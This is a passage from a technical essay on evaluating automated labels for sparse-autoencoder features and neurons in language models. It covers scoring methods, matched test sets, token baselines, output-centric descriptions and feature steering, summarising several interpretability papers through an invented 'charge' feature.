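| Guess from "accusing someone of a crime" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The guesses from the token label "charge" have a correlation of 1 with the real activations. Those from the semantic label have a correlation of 0.88, because the scorer reasonably expected some activation on "prosecutor". In a second sentence, "The grand jury voted to indict the mayor", the feature reaches 5 on "indict". The scorer guesses 8 from the semantic label and 0 from the token label. Over both sentences, the correlation is 0.89 for the token label and 0.88 for the semantic label. The token label scores slightly higher even though its guesses missed one of the two firings, because a correlation gives the most weight to the highest activations.

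Real neurons usually score far lower. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, the average for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL was 0.147. They also describe a more demanding version called ablation scoring, in which researchers run the model with the guessed activations in place of the real ones and measure how much its next-token predictions change:

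score = 1 − (change caused by the guesses) / (change caused by using the neuron's mean activation everywhere)

A perfect label scores 1, and a label no better than a constant scores 0. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

In the detection and fuzzing tests described earlier, Paulo and colleagues asked the scorer yes-or-no questions instead of having it guess activations. The scorer receives a label and five texts in random order and answers 1 or 0 for each, judging the whole text in detection and the marked tokens in fuzzing. In a fuzzing test of the "charge" feature, `The prosecutor read the <<charge>> aloud` is marked correctly and `The prosecutor <<read>> the charge aloud` is not. They argue that the tests can ignore activation strength because an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere,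 so predicting whether it fires accounts for most of its variation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs about $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

Detection and fuzzing favour different labels. Paulo and colleagues warn that a label which identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. It fires mostly on "is", and its label begins "verbs that link a subject to additional information". When "is" was marked, the scorer matched it to the label. On whole texts, the scorer rejected "this is technically correct syntax" and accepted a sentence about a neuroscientist that doesn't contain "is". A fuzzing score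 far above the detection score is an easily checked sign that a label describes the tokens better than the contexts.

Embedding scoring has the opposite bias. A small model converts the label and each text into lists of numbers, and the score measures whether the texts that activate the feature are more similar to the label than the other texts are. One feature, which fires on words such as "plus", scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, since sentences containing "plus" can be about anything. Another, labeled as responding to words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding because most of its texts mentioned movement. It scored only 0.04 on simulation because the scorer could not predict which words would activate the feature.

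Fuzzing and simulation ranked 800 labels similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.44. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the human raters judged how well a label described particular texts, and a rater who never sees the sentence about the phone has no reason to give the label "charge" a lower rating.

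### Why the usual test barely separates the labels

A typical test set has 50 texts where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't. Suppose the "charge" feature fires strongly in most of the first 50, so that 45 contain "charge" and five contain another accusing word. Suppose also that the random texts contain neither and that the scorer applies each label perfectly.

The token label correctly classifies the 45 firing texts that contain "charge" and all 50 random texts, so it scores 95%. The semantic label classifies every text correctly and scores 100%. The scores differ because of only five texts, and a real scorer's mistakes could easily hide that difference.

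Testers can catch one of the token label's errors by using a better sample of firing texts. Only one in six of this feature's firings is on "charge". If the testers drew evenly from all the firings, about eight of the 50 firing texts would contain "charge", and the token label's score would drop to about 58%.

But sampling texts where the feature fires can't reveal the error about the phone, because the feature stays silent there. Random texts rarely reveal it either. Paulo and colleagues point out that random texts can't show whether a feature fires on a token generally or only in a particular context, because the token is unlikely to occur in them. If one text in 1,000 uses "charge" in a non-legal sense, there is a 95% chance that 50 random texts won't include one.

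The problem is worst for a feature that fires only on "charge" in legal texts. Every text it fires on contains "charge", and almost none of the random texts do. The label "charge" would score 100% even though it omits the legal context the feature depends on.

Testing on text in its natural proportions doesn't solve the problem, because if a feature fires in one text out of 1,000, predicting that it never fires is correct 99.9% of the time. Testers include extra texts where the feature fires to avoid this, and they need to include extra near misses for the same reason.

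### Four matched groups of texts

A fairer test varies the token and the meaning separately, which gives four groups of texts. Here are invented results for 25 texts in each group:

| Group | Example | Texts where the feature fires | "Charge" is right | "Accusing someone of a crime" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Charge" as a legal accusation | The prosecutor read the charge aloud. | 24 | 24 | 24 |
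| "Charge" in another sense | The phone holds its charge for two days. | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Another accusing word | The grand jury voted to indict the mayor. | 22 | 3 | 22 |
| Neither | She watered the tomatoes before breakfast. | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| All 100 texts | | 47 | 53% | 95% |

With the same feature and labels as before, the token label's score has fallen from 95% to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the semantic label's score has fallen by only five percentage points.

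A feature that fires on "charge" anywhere would fire only in the top two groups, so the token label would score 100% and the semantic label 50%. A feature that fires on "charge" only in legal accusations would fire only in the top group, and both labels would score 75%. A tie at 75% suggests that the right label has to mention both the token and its context.

The test depends on the choice of texts in each group. If every "neither" text is about gardening, a feature for general legal language would produce the same counts as a feature for accusations. That group should therefore include sentences such as "The judge adjourned the hearing until Monday", which uses legal language but contains no accusation. The four groups could also fail to show that a feature is polysemantic, for example that it fires on recipes as well as accusations, so testers still need a broad sample of the places where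 the feature fires.

Finding texts for the second group takes some effort because the tester has to think of other contexts in which the token might occur. Paulo and colleagues suggest automating the search by looking for features whose directions are close to that of the feature being tested. For example, if the dictionary has a nearby feature for charging batteries, the texts that activate it are good candidates. They report no results from this method, but they cite earlier work which found that many existing labels can't distinguish features this similar.

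One can object that a balanced test is artificial. Someone who uses the "charge" feature only to search court records will rarely encounter texts about phone batteries, so the token label's mistakes on those texts will do them little harm. That is a good reason to report the result for each group as well as the total. The person searching court records would still want to know about the 22 texts with other accusing words that the token label missed.

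### How much of the activation does the token explain?

Accuracy counts right and wrong answers. A related measure is the share of the variation in a feature's activation, a, that a given way of grouping the texts accounts for:

share = Var(E[a | group]) / Var(a)

Here E[a | group] is the average activation within a group. The share is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if the activation never varies within a group.

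This can be applied to the matched test by counting a firing as 1 and silence as 0. The feature fires in 47 of the 100 texts, so Var(a) is 0.47 × 0.53, or 0.2491. It fires in 25 of the 50 texts with "charge" and 22 of the 50 without, so the averages are 0.50 and 0.44. Each is 0.03 away from the overall average of 0.47. The presence of "charge" therefore explains 0.03² / 0.2491, or about 0.4% of the variation.

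Grouping the same texts by whether they contain a legal accusation gives averages of 0.92 and 0.02. Each is 0.45 from the overall average, so this grouping explains 0.45² / 0.2491, or about 81%, of the variance.

Both figures depend on the balance of the test set. The table below gives the shares for three test sets. The mixed set keeps the firing rates from the matched test and changes only the number of texts in each group. The middle column groups texts by exact word, so "charge", "indict" and "accuse" each have their own average (assuming the feature fires equally often on all the other accusing words).

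| Test set | "Charge" or not | Exact word | Legal accusation or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: 45 "charge" in law, 5 other accusing words, 50 neither | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed: 45 "charge" in law, 5 "charge" elsewhere, 5 other accusing words, 45 neither | 61% | 75% | 90% |
| Matched: 25 of each | 0.4% | 39% | 81% |

A claim such as "the token explains 82% of this feature" means little without a description of the test set. Including the strength of each firing also changes the shares. If the feature's activation is 9 whenever it fires on "charge" and 5 whenever it fires on the other words, the matched test gives 9% for "charge" and 69% for legal accusations.

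The middle column is a small version of the token-lookup baseline, which Bills and colleagues compared with GPT-4's explanations. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the baseline is a table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token. To predict the neuron's activation on a text, one looks up each token and ignores everything around it. On the texts used to build the table, no prediction based on the current token alone can have a lower average squared error. Whatever variation remains must come from context:

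Var(a) = Var(E[a | token]) + E[Var(a | token)]

The table shows how well a neuron's activation can be predicted from its typical response to each token, without context. If the table predicts the neuron almost perfectly, context can explain little more, though a semantic label may still be a convenient summary of the tokens. If a label predicts much better than the table on new text, the neuron must depend on context.

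The comparison can also help find neurons worth studying. According to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues, Dan Mossing found many non-trivial neurons, including neurons for similes, by comparing them with token baselines. Words such as "like" appear in many sentences that contain no simile, so a table of average activations for each token presumably predicts simile neurons badly. This filter is useful because OpenAI described most of the neurons with high-scoring labels as "not very interesting".

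A lookup table is a stronger baseline than a prime-token label. In the matched test it explains 39% of the variation, compared with 0.4% for "charge" alone, because it also has entries for "indict" and "accuse". Single tokens can predict a meaning-based feature fairly well, since most words have a usual meaning. A feature for accusations will therefore look partly token-based in this comparison, and only the texts that use "charge" in other senses show that it isn't.

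*Neuron to Graph* uses two other versions. One stores the highest activation observed for each token in ten example texts, and predicts zero for tokens that weren't in them. If a neuron fires strongly on "charge" in a court report, this table also predicts a strong firing on "charge" in a text about phone batteries. It catches most firings but also produces many false alarms. The other version stores each token together with the five before it, so it misses firings whenever the wording changes.

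### An early audit of GPT-4's labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this kind on OpenAI's labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in simulation and checked each label in both directions.

To test whether a neuron fires on what its label covers, researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each one. To test whether the label covers what the neuron fires on, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

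The labels tested were among the top 0.6% by OpenAI's own measure. The neurons fired on 64% of the words that their labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the words on which the neurons fired (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The labels therefore contained real information, but they were wrong about as often as a prime-token label in the matched test.

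The labels' original scores barely predicted their F1 scores, with a correlation of −0.1. This may be partly because all 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with F1.

Huang and colleagues use an example to show how a bad label can get a perfect score. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the label "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five top-activating texts and five random ones. If a fraction n of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random texts does is

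1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

When n is 0.1%, the test has only a 0.5% chance of including a text that could expose the mistake, but deliberately including "2001" exposes it immediately.

In the paper, labels about form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. A label about form is not quite the same as a prime-token label, and the paper doesn't compare the recall of the two groups. Still, the difference suggests that GPT-4's semantic labels were more likely to predict firings that didn't happen.

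Matched comparisons can show that a label is too narrow. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to small or minor changes, issues or improvements. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "a negligible impact on the economy" and "a drastic impact on the economy". The neuron's activations were similar for both, so it seems to respond to the size of something, whether large or small. GPT-4's semantic label had the right subject but covered only half of what the neuron did.

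Another neuron had the label "days of the week". When it failed to fire on the name of a day, the word "on" did not come before that name. It also fired consistently on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". Three of the four matched groups therefore appear in real data: days after "on", days without it, and other words after "on". The results support a label that mentions the preposition.

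Most of the firings that the labels missed had a different cause. The neurons fired on coherent groups of words unrelated to the label, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons. That part of the error comes from using neurons as the unit of study, and the figures of 64% and 50% shouldn't be applied to SAE features or to more recent explainers.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons play the part in the model's processing that their labels suggest. They used interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's activation from one text into the model's processing of another:

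1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and save the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

If the neuron represents the year, replacing it should change the answer. The tests covered six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each and 256 pairs of texts per task. For each concept, the researchers ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to it, then replaced a growing percentage, starting from the top.

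On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked no better than choosing them at random. Labels did beat random choice for numbers, but they did far worse than the simple method of choosing neurons that were highly active on the relevant words and less active on others. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons ranked highest by this method accounted for 80% of the effect.

Word-by-word activations did strikingly better than written descriptions here, but the comparison was unequal because the simple method selected neurons using the same inputs on which they were then tested, whereas GPT-4 had written its labels from other texts. The experiments also provide little evidence about any individual label, since the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour.

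### When the feature itself has gaps

In the matched test, the "charge" feature did not activate on three of the 25 texts with other accusing words. The semantic label may be slightly too broad, or it may be as good as any phrase could be and the feature may be unreliable.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these possibilities in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the label. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate a feature and have it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding automatically written labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. From the samples they examined, they thought this was because the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

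They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 2,061 met the conditions for the test, and 1,347 of those had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Most of the features did well, but 82 of the 1,347 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. For these features, a label can match every known example and still be unreliable for predicting new ones.

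Low sensitivity could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, human annotators took 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature and compared them with the feature's real examples. They rated 79% of the new texts "indistinguishable". They gave real examples mixed in with the new texts the same rating 83% of the time, so the imitations were nearly as good as the originals.

One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. A broad feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra because a narrower algebra feature fires there instead. Similarly, the "charge" feature might miss some uses of "indict" if the dictionary also had a feature for "indict" alone. Larger dictionaries have more of these narrow features, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features but 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million.

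High sensitivity doesn't favour either kind of label, though. If a feature fires on "charge" in a court report, an imitation of that report will probably contain "charge" too, so the feature would fire on it whether it responds to the word or to the accusation. The method also doesn't test whether the feature fires outside the pattern.

Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired on fewer than 15 texts in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when their texts were cut to ten tokens on either side of the firing. The second condition avoids attributing the effects of cutting to the feature, but it removes features that need a long context, which prime-token labels describe worst. Together, the conditions excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones, so the dictionaries' averages cover quite different fractions of their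 features. However, Tian and colleagues found that the decline remained after they accounted for how often features fire.

### High scores from models that have learned nothing

A label can pass the usual tests without describing anything that the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, demonstrated this on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (Transformers are the type of network that these and nearly all other current language models use.) They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

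- the normal, trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings
- a control, in which each token received new random numbers every time it appeared

They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write labels for them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. Only the control scored near chance.

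The shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues, described earlier, suggests an explanation. An SAE can learn single-token features even from a model that has learned nothing, and an explainer can describe those features correctly, so the labels will score well. In the control, a token has no consistent representation, so the SAE has no such feature to learn. Heap and colleagues offer two broader hypotheses, that random networks preserve the sparse structure already in language or that they add some of their own. Their toy-model experiments gave some support to both.

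The scores do sometimes differ between trained and random models. For the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores clearly distinguished trained from random models with a single layer. Heap and colleagues conclude that a dictionary with a high average score may have captured little beyond which tokens are in the text. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend that researchers routinely run the same tests on a randomised model for comparison.

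A different measure did reveal the effect of training. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the fraction p(t) of its total activation that fell on each token t, then the entropy of those fractions:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

The entropy is zero if all the activation is on one token, and rises as the activation spreads across more tokens. In the trained models, it increased from early to late layers. In the random versions, it tended to be lower and didn't increase with depth, which suggests that most of their features were still responding to one or a few tokens.

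Entropy is useful for comparing whole dictionaries, but for a single feature it has the same weakness as Cho and colleagues' purity measure, because Heap and colleagues calculated it from the top-activating examples. For the invented "charge" feature, the entropy of those examples would be zero. If it were calculated from all of the feature's firings, with "indict" and "accuse" equally common, it would be 1.09, almost the maximum for three tokens.

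## Does either kind of label say what the feature does to the model's output?

Both kinds of label describe the text that makes a feature fire, not the feature's effect on the model's output. That effect depends on the feature's direction dᵢ and on how later layers use it, and a list of activating texts contains neither.

When OpenAI published its GPT-4 labels, it acknowledged that a label can describe when a neuron fires without explaining what the neuron does to the output. Its example was a neuron that fires on full stops. Such a neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. It would fire in the same places either way, so "full stops" would be a correct label in both cases, and more examples of its firing wouldn't show which was true. Switching the neuron off might, because the model would then either start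 its sentences in lower case or write the wrong number of sentences when asked for five.

### Units that predict the next token

For some units, the effect is much easier to describe than the input. GPT-2 Large has a neuron that helps it predict " an" rather than " a". Given a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree and then "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model gives " an" a probability of 64%. If "lemon" replaces "apple", the model gives " a" a higher probability than " an".

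The researchers who found the neuron copied its activation from the apple run into the lemon run and measured how much of the difference between the logits of " an" and " a" this restored. If the difference were 2 for apples and −2 for lemons, for example, a result of 0 would count as 50%. Copying the neuron's activation recovered 50%. Copying the output of its whole layer recovered 49%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing overall.

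The neuron fires most strongly on tokens that come just before " an". The token is "picked" in the apple sentence, but it could be almost any word, so a prime-token label would be useless. A semantic-pattern label would be little better, because the texts it fires on needn't share a subject. The output label "say 'an'" is short and fits well.

Output labels can also be too narrow. The weights of a second neuron in GPT-2 Large suggested that it predicts " though", but its top examples showed that it also predicts " however". The label "say 'though'" would omit "however", just as "charge" omits "indict".

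One output can also have several unrelated triggers. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for neurons whose output weights closely match one token's embedding, then traced which attention heads activated them. For a neuron that predicts "number", one head was active in texts about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in texts about identification, such as "passport number". This neuron would look polysemantic from its inputs, although it promotes one word. Such clear cases may be uncommon, since GPT-4's descriptions of when a head was active in GPT-2 Large scored 0.575 on average, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

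An explainer can miss the token that follows a feature's peaks. With the older number format, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled one Neuronpedia feature "citation numbers". The newer method labelled it "say 8" because "8" came after every peak. However, Lin notes that the tokens the feature raises most have nothing to do with 8. The label describes which token comes next in the examples, and nobody has shown that the feature causes the model to write "8". The feature could still do so through later layers, whose effects the list of raised tokens doesn't cover.

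For the "cities" feature, by contrast, the older method described the top texts as a mix of locations, political words and code, while the tokens the feature raised were all cities. The new label describes the output better, but it lacks the word "say", so a reader would probably expect the feature to fire on the names of cities.

### Two ways to measure the effect

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two methods of writing labels from a feature's effect. The first, VocabProj, projects the feature's direction onto the vocabulary:

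scores = W_U · LayerNorm(dᵢ)

W_U is the matrix that produces the logits, as in EleutherAI's list of raised tokens, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step just before it. Together they produce one score per token. An explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description.

The second method, TokenChange, runs the model. It sets the feature to a high value m at every position in 32 random prompts and calculates, for each token t:

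change(t) = average of [ logit of t with the feature at m − logit of t without the change ]

The explainer then receives the 20 tokens at each end of the list. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication but skips the later layers, while TokenChange includes them. Suppose the "charge" feature's direction adds 3 to the logit of "against", but a later layer responds to the feature by subtracting 4. VocabProj would list "against" as promoted, although the net change is −1.

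Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these methods with labels from top examples on more than 10,000 features and neurons, using two tests:

- **Input:** Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that should not. The label passes if the first five produce a higher average activation.
- **Output:** The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think that", with the feature steered up or down. It does the same for two random features. Gemini must choose which of the three sets of texts matches the label, so guessing scores 33%.

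The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input result first:

| Source of the label | Gemma 2 SAE features | Llama 3.1 SAE features | Llama 3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, as raw data for one label | 66.6 / 64.9 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
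| All three finished labels, joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

(The SAE features here come from dictionaries for the model's main activations between layers.)

Labels from top examples did best of the three single methods on the input test in every case. They usually did worst on the output test, but for the Llama features they beat VocabProj and matched TokenChange. For Gemma, giving the explainer all the raw data improved on the best single method by 10 points on the input test and about 8 on the output test.

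Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that part of the input gain may come from length, because a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature. They also warn that the output test is noisy, and for the neurons no method did much better than guessing.

In one of their cases, a feature fires on phrases such as "a full out bidding war" and "only way Amazon wins this game", and its top examples suggest a label about bidding and competition. Its direction promotes "war" in several languages. Combining the two suggests that the feature promotes "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "culture wars", which neither would be enough to predict alone.

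To see how often the two sides differ, the researchers compared the labels from top examples and from VocabProj for 100 Gemma features by hand:

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In one case of the second kind, the input label was about political events and milestones, and the output label was about days, weeks and months. The analysis covered only labels that had passed both tests, so these shares may not hold for features in general.

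The tokens a feature promotes or suppresses can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and tried prompts based on these tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main activations, but only 9% of those from its feed-forward layers. In 73% of the successful cases, one such token after the usual start-of-text marker was enough.

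Both methods have trouble with effects that don't correspond to words. A feature that tracks position in a text, for example, may have no informative list of tokens.

### When the promoted tokens describe the input

A list of promoted tokens can be misleading about the output, especially in early layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares two features of Gemma 2. VocabProj gives a clear list for both, with forms of "primary" for one and forms of "hair" for the other. When the "hair" feature was strengthened, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but strengthening the "primary" feature made it write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

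Gemma 2 uses the same table of embeddings to read tokens and to predict them. A direction that represents "the current token is 'primary'" will therefore also score highly for "primary" as an output, even if the feature's effect is to promote whatever usually comes after that word. In that case, "primary" is a good prime-token label, but "say 'primary'" would be a bad description of what the feature does to the output.

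Arad and colleagues use two scores to tell such features apart. The input score is the fraction of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. For the output score, they run the model on "In my experience," with and without strengthening the feature. Each time they take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank r and probability p, and calculate

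P = (1 − r / vocabulary size) × p

The output score is how much P increases when the feature is strengthened. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, so a prime-token label would name something other than hair.

In a sample of 100 features from each layer, high input scores were typical in the first half of the model, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. A prime-token label is therefore most likely to be useful in the first half of the model, where it indicates least about the output.

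Features with equally good prime-token labels can differ in their effects. Cho and colleagues set single-token features to zero and measured the logit of each feature's own token. The logit fell in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and dictionary they tested. Zeroing features for numbers lowered it by 0.52 on average, but zeroing features for ordinary nouns lowered it by only 0.06, and only 13% of the noun features changed it by more than 0.1. In early layers, zeroing a feature mainly disrupted later layers, while in late layers it changed the output directly.

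The result also depended on the dictionary. With the Llama Scope dictionaries, the token's rank returned to within a factor of two of its original value in 96–98% of cases, so the rest of the model largely made up for the missing feature. "The word 'told'" could be an accurate label for a feature whether or not removing it matters.

### Reading both sides from the weights

Two papers from 2026 derive descriptions mainly from the model's weights, which avoids depending on a handful of top examples. Liu and Deng calculate one list of tokens for each side of an SAE feature:

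input scores = wᵢ · (each token's embedding)

output scores = the VocabProj scores above

Here wᵢ is the pattern that the encoder detects. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, many features in the first layers have a coherent list of input tokens, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Almost no features have a coherent list of output tokens at the start of the model, but over half do in the last layer.

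In the two Gemma 2 models, about 24% and 26% of features have coherent output lists. These figures depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting the features. One criterion is that the top ten tokens have similar spellings. A feature that promotes "Paris", "London" and "Tokyo" would probably fail this criterion, so the method undercounts features with a broader meaning.

To check the lists, Liu and Deng switched off each feature where it fired most strongly. For features with coherent lists, the logit of the top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison features of the same size that fired at the same position, it changed by 0.02 to 0.13.

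Other features act mainly on attention, and some of these change which positions the next layer draws information from. In each test, the median change in that pattern from removing them was at least 43 times that from removing a comparison feature. A list of promoted words would not describe this effect. OpenAI's hypothetical sentence counter might be similar if it passed a count to later layers without favouring any particular next word.

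*Circuit Insights* (2025) also reads features from weights, but for transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation. In later layers of Gemma 2 2B, it finds features that link a token to a predictable next one, as in "apologize for". The prime-token label for this feature would be "apologize" and the output label would be "say 'for'". Understanding the feature requires both.

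Neurons are harder to read this way because they usually mix several concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights w into parts, which they call vocabulary channels. Their method, ROTATE, searches for a direction v that minimises

1 − cos(v, w) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores)

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near zero. The first part keeps v close to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance. After finding one channel, the method hides its main tokens and searches again, up to 50 times.

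The researchers had the model put a neuron's output weights into words. Removing a channel from the weights made that channel's tokens 87–90% less frequent in the resulting text, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. This shows that the channels are separate, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's ordinary writing.

The researchers also combined channels from the input weights into labels and had a language model judge whether these or Choi and colleagues' labels, which come from top examples, better explained a given activation. The weight-based labels won 63–69% of comparisons on examples ranked 100th to 500th by activation strength. Against labels that combined top examples with projected tokens, they did about equally well on the strongest examples and won more clearly on weaker ones. Their main advantage is that they describe inputs that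 top examples miss.

### Choosing a feature to steer

Someone who wants a model to write about a concept will often search for a feature whose label mentions that concept. The search can fail even when the label correctly describes the feature's inputs, as it would for the "primary" feature.

Arad and colleagues strengthened each feature, had the model write 50 short texts, and counted how often the feature's promoted tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. This comparison is partly circular because the output score also depends on those tokens.

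AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, is more independent. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them gets an overall score of 0.

On Gemma 2 9B, choosing features by output score raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement the paper claims is relative to the scores AxBench reported for SAEs, 0.19 and 0.14. Compared with the researchers' own unfiltered features, the gains were 86% and 21%. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

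In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the SAEs with the most accurate labels also steer best. They compared 90 SAEs of five types on three models, measuring interpretability with a version of the detection test and steering with AxBench.

They then compared every pair of SAEs. A pair agrees if the SAE with the better labels also steers better. Ignoring ties, the measure they used is

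τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, which means the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The association was strongest among SAEs with the fewest active features and disappeared among those with the most.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its next token. They measured confidence by −log p, where p is the highest probability the model gives any token. If strengthening a feature raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, this value falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They tried features that produced large changes in either direction and kept whichever steered best.

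This selection raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over selection by output score, but that figure is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features. Comparing the average scores directly gives an improvement of about 30%.

Among the selected features, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison covers whole dictionaries, so label and steering could still be linked for individual features. But it shows that a high average label score is a poor reason to choose a dictionary for steering.

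Measuring activations more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activations best track a behaviour is not the best way to produce that behaviour. Even features chosen partly for their effect can be hard to steer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of such features in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model did not respond within the tested range, compared with 46% in layer 36.

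An output label also implies that a feature has much the same effect on every prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) questions this, citing earlier work in which the effect of steering varied with the prompt and was sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended. Anyone choosing a feature should therefore check what strengthening it does on several unrelated prompts before relying on its label.

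### Reading a graph and watching for a concept

In an attribution graph, an input label helps the reader interpret the arrows into a feature, which show what made it fire. An output label helps with the arrows out of it, which show what it contributed to. Suppose the "say 8" feature appears just before the model writes "8". If it were labeled "citation numbers", a reader might conclude that the model was treating the text as a list of references. The label "say 8" makes the link to the answer look obvious, but it doesn't explain why the model chose 8. The reader has to follow the incoming arrows to find that out, and check the outgoing one to see whether the feature contributed to "8" in this case.

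Someone who uses a feature to monitor text for a concept needs to know when the feature fires, but may not need to know how it affects the output. The danger is that a feature with a semantic label might fire only on a particular word.

Suppose a monitor for accusations uses a feature that fires on "charge" in any sense. Of 10,000 texts, 100 contain an accusation, and 30 of those use the word "charge". Another 200 texts use it for batteries, fees and so on. The monitor flags 230 texts, of which 30 (13%) contain an accusation, and misses the other 70 accusations. As with the Morocco feature, a steering test on a prompt about the label's topic might not reveal the mistake.

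## Which methods write labels that state both the token and its context?

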